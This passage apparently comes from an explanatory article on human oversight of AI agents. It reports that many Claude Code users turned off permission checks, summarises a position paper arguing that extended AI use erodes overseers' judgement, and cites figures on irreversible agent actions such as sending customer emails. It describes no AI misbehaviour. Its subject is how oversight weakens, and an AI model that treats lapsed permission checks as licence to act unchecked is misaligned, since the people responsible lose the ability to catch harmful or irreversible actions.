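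Many users seem to give the model wider permissions for convenience. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Auto mode has since become the default, so the February figures describe choices that many new users no longer face.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that experience makes people better overseers. They argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical judgement that oversight requires, and that developers should design systems to maintain that judgement. Their position paper reports no new experiment, but interruption rates can't settle the question because they don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

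A shop should be cautious about copying programmers, who can test code before they release it and restore an earlier version. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, about half were for software engineering, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The company's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which a support agent does routinely.
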